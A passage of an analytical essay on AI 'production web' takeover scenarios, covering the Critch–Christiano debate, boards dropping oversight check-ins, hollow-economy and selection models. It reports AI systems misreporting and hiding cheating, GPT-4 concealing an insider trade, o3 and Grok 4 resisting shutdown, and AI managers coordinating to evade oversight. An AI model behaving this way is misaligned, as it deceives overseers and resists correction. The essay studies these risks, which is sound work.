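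For example, suppose I spend all my money on your products, and you get 1 unit of benefit from each dollar you spend on your own production and 1.5 units from each dollar you spend on my products. If you buy nothing from me, you end up with all the money and get 1 unit of benefit each round for every dollar in the economy. If you spend everything on my products, we each end up with half the money, so you get 0.75 units for every dollar in the economy. Buying from me would have to double your benefit per dollar spent just to make up for the money you no longer hold.

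Cai and colleagues then add a case with two powerful AI agents and two people, in which either AI gives any buyer more per dollar than either person does. They find that the AIs never buy from the people, and that the people therefore don't buy from the AIs either, because the money they spent would never come back to them. Each pair trades only within itself, which looks much like a closed production loop alongside a separate human economy.

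This result depends heavily on fixing how much benefit each dollar buys. In an ordinary market, people whose work sold poorly would lower their prices, and at some price they would usually be worth hiring again. Cai and colleagues' model rules this out. It better describes a world in which people have already cut their prices to the least they can live on and the machines are still cheaper. People also fare rather well in the model because they can keep trading with each other undisturbed, whereas in the production-web story the human and automated economies need the same land and water.

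Companies could become able to do without people long before they had a reason to. Even while trade continued, people would have less bargaining power, because the companies could survive without their work or purchases. A fall in the cost of machines could also give companies a reason to replace people.

### How much of the supply chain still needs people

Much of the recent evidence on AI and jobs comes from offices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Salesforce, which replaced 4,000 customer-support agents, and the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Companies have reasons to blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, so these examples don't show exactly how much work AI took over. They fit the beginning of version 1a, but they are little evidence of whether machines can do physical work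 such as mining copper or repairing pumps.

Critch and Russell's diagram of a self-contained production web connects a handful of automated industries, all of which involve physical work. Mining is probably among the easier ones to automate. Some large open-pit mines already use driverless trucks and drills that operators supervise remotely. People still decide where to dig, handle explosives, change worn parts and repair the vehicles. Underground mines are often harder to automate because space is tight and conditions change as the digging advances.

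Chip factories look even more automated, since overhead carriers move silicon wafers between tools and people rarely touch them. But the factories still need technicians to install and service the tools, and engineers to track down the causes of defects. The tools come from a long chain of specialist suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits, and its skilled staff assemble them and get them working in customers' factories. A chip factory with an empty production floor could therefore depend on thousands of people elsewhere.

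A production web might avoid some of this by using older chips, which need less precise equipment. It only needs a set of products good enough to make more of each other. It would still need pure silicon, chemicals, gases, optics and precise motors, all of which people currently help to make.

Construction is further from running without human workers. Factories can make parts of buildings in advance, and machines can dig, lift and pour, but people drive most of those machines and do much of the fitting by hand. Every site is different, and a robot that works well on a flat factory floor may struggle with mud, stairs or a wall that isn't quite straight. This is a serious obstacle for a production web, which can't grow without new factories, mines and power lines.

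Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has used its own robots to make other robots for many years. But the steel, magnets, bearings and chips come from other companies, and people set up the production lines and step in when something goes wrong. Making robots without any human workers would require automating that work, as well as the suppliers, their own suppliers and the companies that maintain all their equipment.

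Repair may be the hardest step to automate, and every other industry depends on it. A production line repeats the same movements thousands of times, while a repair worker has to find the fault, reach parts that may be hard to get to and deal with unexpected damage. Until robots can make repairs reliably, companies will need human workers to do them, even if software hires and directs those workers, as in Grey and Segerie's scenario.

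Economists could measure how close automated companies are to producing without human workers by adding up all the human work behind a robot or a unit of electricity, including suppliers' work. Statistical agencies already publish input-output tables and employment figures by industry that would allow a rough estimate. Most of the dependence on people would remain if the total fell only because one factory had replaced its staff. Companies would be close to producing without human workers if it fell towards zero across mining, chips, construction and repair together.

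Companies might also do without repair workers by designing machines so that robots could swap out whole modules and throw the broken ones away. That would be wasteful, but a loop can still grow with some waste. In the two-industry example, if both industries used up twice as many machines because nobody mended them, the growth factor would fall from 2 to about 1.45, so the economy would still grow by almost half each round.

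## Whether companies that follow instructions can still fail their owners

Companies that could produce without workers or customers would still have owners, and obedient software would look after those owners if the companies' boards told it to. The main dispute about the production web is whether the owners could still lose everything. Critch, Christiano and others debated this in 2021 in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

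### Why an aligned company would stop paying its owners

Vanessa Kosoy, who does mathematical research on AI alignment, read the stories as cases of ordinary misalignment. She thought the management assistants and the DAOs didn't serve their own users' goals, so she couldn't see what the stories added. She accepted that AI systems loyal to different users might get stuck in an outcome that was worse for all of them, but didn't see that happening in the stories. Critch replied that he had meant exactly that kind of outcome, and asked her to point to one decision that showed a system badly misaligned with its user.

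Christiano sided with Kosoy, though he thought the post described too few decisions for anyone to do this. He asked instead why a company would maximize production if its software served its shareholders. A company that served its shareholders would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains all of that, but not what the company does with the proceeds. People usually produce things to get something else they want, so Christiano asked when a company would lose the ability to give its resources to its owners.

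He also asked why the software in the story doesn't explain what is going on to the bewildered board members. Near the end, the companies can still get electricity and build factories. If they served their owners, he argued, they should put the same effort into securing food and oxygen once those ran short.

Christiano could think of a couple of explanations. Perhaps the first automated chief executives were aligned but handed over to successors that weren't, in which case Kosoy was right. Or perhaps they wanted to help people but would lose to rivals if they did. Then he wanted to know what the trade-off was, because a company can keep accumulating resources and still listen to its owners about how to use them. (He also calculated that providing for people would cost a company very little of its competitive position, which is a question about competition more than about obedience.)

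Part of the disagreement was about words. Christiano read Critch's description of the companies' opaque goals as a plain statement that the companies were misaligned. Critch would have called them "imperfectly aligned", but he was happy to accept "misaligned".

### Alignment by degrees

Critch thought it was dangerous to treat alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He pointed out that 0.9999, unlike 1, ends up nowhere near 1 when multiplied by itself a million times. If each decision preserved 99.99% of the owners' remaining interests, 99% would be left after 100 decisions, 37% after 10,000 and almost nothing after a million.

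This calculation assumes that each error takes a share of whatever the earlier ones left. If each decision lost 0.01% of its own value and didn't affect the others, a million decisions would lose only 0.01% of their combined value. Even if the errors did compound, a board that fully repaired the damage after every 100 decisions would keep the remaining value from falling much below 99%.

Critch replied to Christiano by describing how boards would give up this kind of correction. At first, each automated chief executive has regular alignment check-ins, where it reports to its human board and takes corrections. The board then finds that these meetings slow the company down and tells the software to act without them. The software may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this,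 but they never reach an agreement.

Christiano was willing to talk about degrees of alignment, but he thought this system was a textbook case of misalignment. It keeps the board content with each decision while the board gets less and less of what it really wants. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and gives them back only if you check every day. He would expect the same behaviour if companies put existing machine-learning systems in charge without any progress on alignment.

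Another commenter suggested that the two were picturing different check-ins. The software would be only slightly misaligned if a few people could complete a check-in in a couple of days, but Christiano's description would fit better if it took a large share of the human effort that went into training the system.

I think Christiano is right about the word, because a system that tries to do what its owners want only when supervised falls short of intent alignment. But the incentive Critch described remains, because a board can know its software is imperfect and still decide supervising it costs too much.

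### The check-in choice as a game

Suppose two rival boards, A and B, each decide whether to keep their check-ins. The first number in each cell is how well board A does by its own standards, and the second is how well board B does by its own.

| | B keeps check-ins | B drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps check-ins | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops check-ins | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Board A gets more by dropping its check-ins, whatever B does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if B keeps its check-ins, and 2 rather than 1 if B drops them. The same is true for B, so both boards drop their check-ins and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get by keeping them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison Critch made.

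We can split these numbers into the effects of speed and drift. Suppose a company that moves faster than its rival takes 2 points from it, and a board without check-ins loses 1 point because its software drifts from what the board wants. When both boards drop their check-ins, neither company is faster, and each board loses 1 point to drift.

If the software didn't drift, both boards could drop their check-ins and still get 3 each. This is the world Christiano wants alignment research to produce. If drift took away more than 2 points, dropping check-ins wouldn't be worth it, and both boards would keep them. The trap exists only between these extremes, where the software works well enough that boards are tempted to drop their check-ins but still drifts enough to need them.

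A partial improvement in alignment can therefore make the boards worse off. If the loss from drift falls from 2.5 points to 1.5, the boards drop their check-ins and each gets 1.5 points instead of 3. Critch made a similar point when he wrote that companies deploy a system once its reliability passes a certain threshold. He expected that threshold to be the level that gives each user an advantage, which may be lower than the level humanity needs.

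In the game, a well-informed board would not accept a greater loss from drift than it would suffer by falling behind. Both boards could therefore be ruined only if falling behind were itself nearly ruinous or if they underestimated the drift. That mistake would be permanent if they could no longer bring back the check-ins.

### Who could make a deal

If the boards can make a binding agreement, they can both keep their check-ins. A penalty of more than 1 point for dropping them is enough, because dropping them always gains a board exactly 1 point. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the penalty has to be more than 2 points.

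The boards might keep an agreement without a court to enforce it if they expect to go on competing. Each can threaten to drop its own check-ins for good if the other does. A board that cheats gets 4 points for one round and 2 from then on, instead of 3 every round, so the threat deters cheating if each further round is at least 50% likely. If the other board takes three rounds to notice, each further round has to be about 79% likely. This delay is a problem here because a company can't easily see how often a rival's board checks in with its software. Critch also mentioned antitrust law, which restricts what competing companies may agree on, and an agreement between two companies does little if a third can take their customers.

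The AI managers might be able to make the deal themselves if they could prove to each other what they would do. Each could then promise to keep its check-ins as long as the other did. Kosoy argued more broadly that if we can align an AI system with one user, we can ask it to design systems that cooperate well, even if it isn't good at cooperating itself. She added that uncooperative systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that their peers would do the same. She thought this needed more research, but found it plausible that solving alignment for single users would largely solve cooperation too.

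I find this persuasive for very capable systems that really serve their boards. But less capable software could arrive first, and boards might give up their check-ins before anyone has a system that could negotiate a way out.

Deals between AI managers would be bad for the boards if the managers cared about growth instead. Two such managers could agree that neither would ever stop for a check-in. Critch similarly worried that the parts of rival cultures responsible for production might cooperate with each other better than the cultures themselves did, and gradually take over. He relied partly on a suggestion by Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI, that groups with unified values can coordinate better than groups with mixed ones.

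Christiano asked for a concrete example and offered one that he thought failed. Suppose American and Chinese widget makers shared what they knew so that the world could make more widgets. An American company that gave its knowledge away would do worse than one that sold it, so competition would favour selling, which would also be better for America. Critch answered that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. But companies that serve their owners can make the same deal, so his answer doesn't show why companies that seek growth would be better at cooperating. The claim that they would be is probably the weakest step in his argument.

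Software could also be loyal but wrong. One commenter imagined countries handing military decisions to AI systems that honestly want to help but are bad at bargaining. The systems persuade their leaders that hair-trigger threats are safe, and a war follows that nobody wanted. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand so much over to such incompetent systems, and he expected AI that powerful to be decent at forecasting the danger. He argued more broadly that governments with honest AI advisers would act to prevent their own destruction. A company could fail its owners in a similar way if an honest AI manager wrongly told the board that check-ins were unnecessary.

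### How a measure can rise while its purpose is lost

One commenter questioned whether companies aim to benefit their shareholders even now. Companies usually aim to maximize share value, which the commenter thought people dangerously confuse with what is good for shareholders. Suppose an investor owns 1% of a chemical company that earns an extra $10 million by polluting a river. Her share of the profit is $100,000, but she lives downstream and the loss of clean water costs her $150,000. The other shareholders live elsewhere and outvote her. If each of them lives downstream from some other company that pollutes, every share price can go up while every shareholder is worse off.

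In this example the software does exactly what the company told it to do, and the fault is in the instruction. Christiano would probably still call the software misaligned with the owners. He described people as investing for a messy range of reasons, such as being safe and having good lives for their children. A system that understood this would at least ask before poisoning the owners' water, though a company might prefer software that never asks.

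Measures can also fail within a single company by rewarding work that harms the owners. Suppose a manager has ten hours to spend on real improvements or on making results look good. An hour of real improvement adds 1 point to both the manager's score and the owners' benefit. An hour spent on appearances adds 2 points to the score but subtracts 1 from the benefit. If the manager switches all ten hours from real improvements to appearances, the score the board sees rises from 10 to 20, while the owners go from a benefit of 10 to a loss of 10.

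This is an example of Goodhart's law, often stated as the rule that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Auditors can fix the problem in this case if they catch more than half of the work on appearances and cancel its points, because real work then earns more than work on appearances. The fix therefore depends heavily on whether people have the resources to check.

### The hollow economy

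*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy around the cost of checking AI's work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most things people can.) In the model, companies use AI for a task when AI costs less than a worker's wage. The cost of checking the work is the checker's wage, multiplied by how long a mistake takes to show up and divided by the checker's experience. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether backing a company was a mistake. If checking costs more than a company is willing to pay, the company may still use the AI and leave other people to bear part of the risk.

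Some of this unchecked work uses up real resources without giving people what they wanted. Catalini and colleagues define the resulting drain as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is the amount of AI work in use, s is the share of it that people can affordably check, and τ (tau) is how well the AI is aligned, from 0 to 1. Unchecked work does no damage if τ is 1, and misaligned AI does none if people check everything. The economy's capital, meaning its machines, buildings and infrastructure, grows by whatever output remains after consumption, wear and this drain.

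Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, people consume 70, and 20 replace worn-out capital. It uses 100 units of AI work, people can check half of it, and alignment is 0.9. The drain is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or 5 units, which leaves 5 for growth.

Now suppose the companies use three times as much AI work, output rises to 120, people can check only 40% of the work, and alignment falls to 0.8. The drain is then 0.2 × 0.6 × 300, or 36 units. If consumption and wear stay the same, capital shrinks by 6 units a year, even though measured output is a fifth higher. Catalini and colleagues call this a "hollow economy". To bring the drain back to 5 units at these levels of checking and alignment, companies would have to cut AI work from 300 units to about 42.

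They expect a collapse if the drain grows faster than productivity. Capital starts to shrink only when the drain exceeds the output left after consumption and wear, but a drain that kept outgrowing productivity would probably reach that point. They expect the collapse to be sudden because hidden faults could surface together. One of their smaller examples is Zillow, an American property company whose pricing software overvalued homes and left it with large hidden risks before its home-buying business collapsed in 2021.

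Alignment in this model also needs upkeep, much like Critch's check-ins. It improves with T, the share of their time people spend on oversight, and decays when AI can do more than people can check. If G is the size of this gap and η (eta) is the rate at which it erodes alignment, alignment settles at T/(T + ηG). With G at 0.4 and η at 1, alignment settles at 56% if people spend half their time on oversight and 20% if they spend a tenth. If they spend none, it falls towards zero.

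That supports Critch only if η is positive, as Catalini and colleagues assume. Christiano would say that software that becomes less aligned when nobody is watching was never properly aligned. If η were zero, any steady amount of oversight would eventually bring alignment to 1. Catalini and colleagues do suggest reducing η by designing systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when oversight weakens.

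Using AI to check AI may help less than it appears to. If a system makes a serious error in 10% of its work and a separate checker misses a tenth of those errors, 1% of the work contains an undetected error. If the checker has the same blind spots as the system, it could miss nearly all the errors, while the company's records show that everything was checked. This is also a problem for Kosoy's suggestion, since people would need a way to know whether the AI systems designing their cooperation were trustworthy.

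The hollow economy is still quite different from a production web. It runs down capital that the companies themselves need, so the machines would be harmed along with everyone else, whereas in Critch's story they keep running. The model also includes no estimate of the drain's size, and it assumes that every unit of unchecked, misaligned work wastes a full unit of output. It therefore shows how measured output could hide a loss to owners, but not that such a loss is likely or that it would kill anyone.

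### Whether human review keeps up

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a familiar version of the problem. It reports that current systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger or harder tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. On very difficult, long-running tasks, the systems quite commonly cheat without making it clear, and AI systems that continue the same project typically don't report the cheating either.

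This is one person's experience and not a measured rate. It fits Christiano's view because the fault lies in individual systems, and it fits Critch's because people keep using those systems anyway.

Catalini and colleagues also cite experimental evidence. Scheurer and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated company. It made an illegal insider trade and hid the reason from its supervisor, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In tests from 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100.

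Other models behaved very differently in those tests. Even under stricter instructions, xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in roughly 72% to 97% of runs, while Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. I think this variation slightly favours Christiano's view, since it suggests developers can address the problem one system at a time. But the tests put older models in artificial situations, and a system that allows a shutdown might still run a company badly.

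Companies may also run short of experienced reviewers. People learn to spot mistakes partly by doing routine work, which companies are now giving to AI. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. This decline could leave fewer experts later, though the study didn't measure how well anyone reviews AI's work. Catalini and colleagues think realistic practice on simulated cases could replace some of the lost training.

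Companies may also have selfish reasons to keep people involved. Athey and colleagues (2020) showed that workers have less reason to gather information if an AI system usually makes the decision. A company that values this information may do better by leaving the decision to a person, even if the AI predicts more accurately. In the check-in game, this benefit would make dropping check-ins less attractive.

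These results don't show whether competition makes boards give up useful oversight. To find out, researchers could follow companies under pressure to speed up, and record how much time people spend on review per unit of output and how many serious mistakes come to light later. If review time fell and mistakes didn't rise, the companies might have dropped checks they no longer needed. If review time fell, mistakes rose, and managers said they would have kept the checks if their rivals had, that would be much better evidence for Critch's argument.

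### What each side would have to show

The two sides agree on more than the argument suggests. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, thought the story was very plausible only if both alignment and coordination were poor, and that greatly improving either would make it implausible. Critch agreed. Christiano thinks intent alignment would be enough to prevent this catastrophe, but not some others that AI could cause.

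The remaining dispute is mostly about whether software can serve its owners well at full speed. To support his view, Christiano would have to show that software can run a company for long periods without check-ins, report unwelcome information to its board and hand over resources when asked. The software would also have to compete with software that does none of this. Researchers could start by giving AI managers small companies to run for months, some with frequent check-ins and some without, and asking the owners whether they got what they wanted.

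Critch would have to show how the owners could suffer a very large loss even though each system tried to serve them. His check-in story gives a plausible first step, but he would still need to explain why the boards couldn't restore the check-ins once they noticed the damage, and why managers that were good at making deals about steel and electricity couldn't make one to limit the damage.

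## Whether competition removes companies that provide for people

A company whose software obeys its owners perfectly can still fail them if its rivals outcompete it. In the 2021 debate, Critch told Christiano that actors that use their resources only to acquire more tend to beat actors that also want something else, such as good relationships between parents and children.

This resembles Pueyo's argument that firms which pay out less outgrow the rest. A company that spends part of its income on food and housing for people could eventually become too small to have any influence, even if it never made a loss.

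How much this matters depends on how fast the company's share of the economy falls, and on whether the company shrinks or only grows more slowly than its rivals. A company can go on feeding people while it grows slowly, but not after it goes bankrupt.

### Christiano's savings example

Christiano thought the effect was real but very slow. He said that if the average saving rate is 99% and one saver saves only 95%, that saver's share falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. He didn't show his calculation, and the result depends on what the saving rate is a percentage of.

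Suppose first that each saver saves a share *s* of income, and that everyone earns the same return *r* on their wealth. Wealth then grows at the rate *sr*, so after *t* years it has multiplied by e^(*srt*). For the wealth of the average saver, who saves 99%, to multiply by 10,000, 0.99*rt* has to be about 9.21. The exponent for someone who saves 95% is 95/99 of that, or 8.84, so their wealth multiplies by about 6,900. Their share of total wealth falls to 69% of its original size.

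Alternatively, people could save a fraction of everything they own each time the economy doubles. Growing 10,000-fold takes about 13.3 doublings, and each one leaves the low saver with 95/99 of their previous share. Raising 95/99 to the power of 13.3 gives 0.58, which is closer to Christiano's figure of one half. The earlier two-industry economy, with its growth factor of 2(1 − *c*), works this way.

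The handicap gets much worse at lower saving rates. In this table, the average saver always saves 99% and the economy always grows 10,000-fold.

| Saving rate | Share kept, saving from income | Wealth multiplies by | Share kept, saving from wealth | Wealth multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900 | 58% | 5,800 |
| 75% | 11% | 1,070 | 2.5% | 250 |
| 50% | 1% | 105 | 0.01% | 1.1 |

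Someone who spends half their income ends up with a hundredth of their original share but is still about 100 times richer, while someone who spends half their wealth at every doubling barely gets richer. Companies usually pay people out of income, so the first case is probably the better guide. But being richer helps less when buying things in fixed supply, such as land, because faster-growing rivals can outbid you.

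The effect in Christiano's example is mild partly because everyone saves nearly everything. If the average savings rate were 8% and the low saver's were 4%, the gap would still be four percentage points, but the low saver's wealth would grow only half as fast as the average. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the low saver would have 1% of their original share. At a 10% return, that growth would take about 1,150 years instead of 93, and the low saver's share would shrink by about 0.4% a year in both cases.

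Gaps in saving rates between people today are wider than four percentage points. Mian, Straub and Sufi, in *What Explains the Decline in r\*?*, found that among Americans born around the same time, the top 10% by income have saving rates 10 to 20 percentage points higher than the other 90%. Over Christiano's 93 years, a 10-point gap would leave the lower saver with about 39% of the original share, and a 20-point gap would leave about 16%. These gaps are between households, and companies might differ by more or less.

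### Why the cost of keeping people alive shrinks

In these calculations, the low saver spends a constant percentage forever. But people need a roughly fixed amount of food and water, however large the economy becomes.

Suppose a company starts by spending half its income on people and then keeps that amount fixed, while its rivals reinvest everything. It then behaves like two companies. One covers the spending on people and never grows, while the other reinvests everything and grows as fast as the rivals. After the rivals have grown 10,000-fold, the company still has about half its original share. If it had kept spending half its income on people, it would have about 1% of its original share.

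This works only if the company's income covers the cost of providing for people at the start. If it doesn't, the company has to sell factories to make up the difference, which lowers its income further, and it eventually fails. So competition is most dangerous to people early on, while the automated economy is still small compared with what people need.

For the very long run, Christiano relied on Shulman's argument about two civilizations spreading through space. One wants to fill the universe with people leading happy lives, and the other only wants to expand. Shulman thought the first would be almost exactly as competitive, because it could expand at nearly full speed and start creating happy lives once there was little left to claim. Its probes would have to carry some extra instructions. He guessed these might slow the probes by a trillionth, which would put them a hundredth of a light-year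 behind after the rival had travelled 10 billion light-years.

Shulman's argument depends on the race ending. If space had unlimited resources, even a trillionth would eventually be decisive, but the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach. The argument also depends on the civilization's values surviving all the copying, which he thought error-correcting codes could ensure. One commenter agreed with the strategy but pointed out that it takes a lot of foresight and self-control.

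Companies on Earth could follow a similar plan, growing as fast as possible and providing for people later. The difference is that people have to eat in the meantime, so the companies' owners would need a steady payment from the start. They would also need software that actually switched from growth to providing for people when the time came.

### Owners who save more than other owners

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, apply much the same reasoning to people who own capital, such as machines and buildings. They expect that almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are wealthiest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs, and specifically to those among them who save the most and invest for the highest long-run return.

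They think the need for workers has prevented this until now. Extra hammers are worth little if nobody is free to use them, so when the rich accumulate capital, returns on it fall and wages rise. They estimate that capital has historically received 20% to 40% of income in developed countries. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit, and capital's share could rise to 100%.

Trammell and Patel also expect rich investors to earn higher returns, partly because many fast-growing companies are open only to large private investors. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Earning lower returns shrinks an investor's share of total wealth, just as saving less does. If the average investor saves everything and earns 10%, someone who also saves everything but earns 9% keeps about 40% of their original share by the time total wealth has grown 10,000-fold.

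*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, objects that easy substitution between machines and workers isn't enough to make capital income dwarf wages in this way. Returns would also have to stay permanently above the cost of replacing worn-out capital plus what savers demand for waiting. If returns fell to that level, people would have no reason to add to their capital, and differences in saving would stop compounding. The reply does accept that wages' share of income would go to zero, however much capital there was, if machines could replace people perfectly in every task.

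Even if Trammell and Patel are right, the winners would be people, who would presumably keep feeding themselves, though everyone else could be left with very little. Competition would select against people altogether only if the best savers were companies that spend nothing on any human owner, as in Pueyo's argument.

### Taxes

Governments already move money from high savers to low savers. Christiano thought taxes typically transfer far more than low savers would lose because of the gap in his example, and a small calculation supports him.

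Suppose two groups of owners start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year. The first group saves all its income, and the second spends 5% of its income. Without taxes, the second group's share of total wealth gradually falls from half towards zero. If a government takes 1% of everyone's wealth each year, divides the money equally between the groups, and both groups reinvest what they receive, the second group's share settles at about 38%. With a 0.1% tax, the share would settle at about 9%.

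Companies could move to countries with lower taxes, and those countries would then grow faster. Christiano expected this to happen even more slowly than the change in shares between savers, and to matter much less than what countries typically seize from each other in war. He thought the most obvious dangers from competition were wars between blocs that save different amounts and a race into space without secure property rights. In a war between blocs, one with a small lead in growth might take everything from the other, and the savings arithmetic doesn't include that possibility.

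Trammell and Patel worry more about capital moving between countries. They argue that a highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme, and that the tax would have to be global.

### Speed in the early years

Critch accepted that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run. But he was concerned about the early period, when he expected companies that cared only about power to outcompete the rest quickly.

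Speed is one plausible reason for a large early advantage. If waiting for human approval cut a company's return from 10% to 5%, it would lose as much ground as a company that spent half its income. By the time its rivals had grown 10,000-fold, it would have 1% of its original share. It could also lose ground much faster. In Grey and Segerie's example, the steel manufacturer ends up buying only from suppliers that answer in seconds, so a slightly slower supplier may lose all its orders.

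But competition over speed removes companies that wait for human decisions more than it removes companies that provide for people. A company can quote a price in a second and still hand its profits to its owners at the end of the year. Paying for a water treatment plant out of those profits doesn't delay any deals. Asking people to approve each decision does slow the company down, and the check-in game showed why boards might stop asking. People then lose out only if the software drifts once nobody is checking it. So competition over speed makes good alignment more important, but it doesn't make an aligned company stop providing for people.

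An exception could arise if the early period were very short and its winners kept their positions afterwards. A company might then put off all spending on people for a year or two to secure mines and factory sites. People could die if every company did this at once and nobody else was growing food.

### A growth-minded group inside a cautious society

Christiano asked why people interested only in power would beat people who cared about human flourishing but still invested to gain influence. Critch answered with a story about two competing societies, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture develops within A that puts efficient business ahead of those values. It changes things too gradually for the leaders of A and B to meet and agree on rules against it.

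The subculture's automated companies make A more productive, and A starts to threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power over the subculture, so B lets a similar subculture develop to keep up. Investors in B support this, because the easiest way to gain influence is often to copy the subculture's companies or buy into them. Eventually these companies dominate both societies.

Critch gave at least a 10% chance to a broader scenario in which two or more cultures keep reducing their control over their technology this century until humanity dies out.

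His story explains how investors who care about people could still come to invest without regard for them. For example, an investor who wants to fund hospitals in thirty years might reasonably buy shares in whichever company is growing fastest now. Christiano agreed that the subculture would have an advantage once everyone was copying it, but he asked how it got ahead in the first place.

The savings arithmetic gives the subculture only a small head start. Someone who invests in a growth-minded company can still spend the money on hospitals later, as long as the company pays out when its shareholders ask. The scenario therefore depends on whether these companies would refuse to pay, and Critch does say that the subculture would have an incentive to trick everyone else into thinking it won't take over.

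### Whether simple goals are easier to coordinate on

Critch's other explanation combined Wei Dai's point about unified values with the idea that a goal like production is easier to unite around than everything people care about. Dai makes a version of his point in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019).

Companies often get more efficient as they grow, but the cost of coordinating their staff rises faster than the number of staff, so eventually they stop growing. Managers have to monitor people, and people hide information or pursue their own careers. Dai argues that if all the workers were AI systems trying to do what the chief executive wanted, these costs would almost disappear and companies could become much bigger. He sees no reason why a single AI, or copies of it, wouldn't be the most efficient way to run a whole economy. He thinks some countries might foresee this,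 nationalize everything and outcompete the others.

One of the gains he mentions comes from merging monopolies. Suppose one monopoly makes a part and another turns it into a finished product, both at no cost. Nobody buys the product at $12, and every dollar off the price sells one more unit. If the companies are separate, the first charges $6 for the part and the second sells 3 units at $9, so together they earn $27. A merged company would sell 6 units at $6 and earn $36.

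Christiano gave the same answer as he had for the widget makers. The companies are still rivals, so the maker of the part charges $6 even if both companies value production. They could make a deal to avoid this, but companies serving people could make the same deal just as easily.

Dai's argument also gives no reason to expect companies that ignore people to win. The workers in his example all serve one person, and copies of an AI that wants people to be well fed would agree with each other just as completely as copies of an AI that wants more steel. According to his argument, unity and size help a company whatever its goal. If he is right, competition could leave one enormous company or country in charge. People's survival would then depend on what its leader wanted, which could be very dangerous but wouldn't be a multipolar failure.

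### Companies willing to harm others

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, bases a broader selection argument on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution: individuals differ, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems would probably meet all three, because companies customize them differently, developers build new versions from old ones, and users copy the versions that work best.

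Hendrycks expects selection to weaken the limits on what AI systems will do. In his example, one company tells its software "don't break the law", and a less responsible company tells its software "don't get caught breaking the law". The second system can do everything the first can and can also break the law when that helps, so it should usually do better. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, describes this process as part of a wider AI race, in which competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in nobody's interest.

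Such selection could be quick if generations are short. Suppose law-abiding and law-breaking systems each run half the market, and the law-breaking ones spread 2% faster per generation. After 100 generations, the law-abiding systems would run about 12% of the market. That would take a century if a generation lasts a year, but about two years if it lasts a week.

Hendrycks imagines systems changing hundreds or thousands of times an hour. But a company can't select the more profitable version of its software before it knows which one that is, and it may take years to learn whether a court will punish a crime. Companies could use simulations to learn the results of some decisions sooner, but probably not to learn whether regulators will eventually notice a poisoned river.

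His conclusion also depends on a broad definition of selfishness. Behaviour counts as selfish if it helps a system spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends harm. Automating a task and leaving someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. A company could do that and still pay all its earnings to its human owners, so evidence that selection favours selfish systems wouldn't show that it favours systems that let people starve.

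Having more options can also be a disadvantage. If everyone knows that a supplier can't cheat, it may get cheaper insurance and better contracts than a supplier that cheats whenever it can get away with it.

Still, harm can create a much larger gap between companies than saving does, because avoiding harm is often an expense that reduces profit itself. Take a company that sells $100 million of chemicals a year and spends $92 million making them. If cleaning its waste costs another $5 million, its profit falls from $8 million to $3 million. That cost is 5% of sales, but the company can now grow only three-eighths as fast as a rival that dumps its waste in the river. By the time the rival has grown 10,000-fold, the clean company has grown about 32-fold, and its size relative to the rival has fallen to 0.3% of what it was. If its margin before cleaning were below 5%, it would lose money and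 go out of business.

Governments can reverse this advantage. If dumping saves $5 million a year and inspectors catch a tenth of the companies that do it, any fine above $50 million makes dumping lose money on average. Selection then favours software that obeys the law, even if only because it calculates that dumping would lose money. When every company has to follow the rule, selection also has less to act on, because no company gains by being the one that doesn't clean its waste. But enforcement has to keep up. If companies learned to hide their waste so well that inspectors caught only one in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed $500 million, which is more than five years of this company's sales.

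## How energy, land, water and air would pass out of human use

A company can spend nothing on people and still leave them the farms and wells they already have. Critch does not explain in his story how people would lose those farms and wells.

People could lose the use of these resources in at least four ways. Companies could outbid people for a resource, damage air or water that nobody owns, take property by force or through a change in the law, or stop making goods for people. These call for different remedies. Owning a farm, for example, protects a family from rising rents but not from poisoned air.

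### Outbidding people for land

Suppose 100 units of farmland are available to rent, and nobody can create any more. People spend $90 a year on land to grow food, and automated companies spend $10 on land for factories and solar panels. The rent settles at $1 a unit, so people get 90 units. The companies then double their spending every year, while people keep spending $90.

| Year | Companies spend | Rent per unit | People get |
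|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $1.00 | 90 units |
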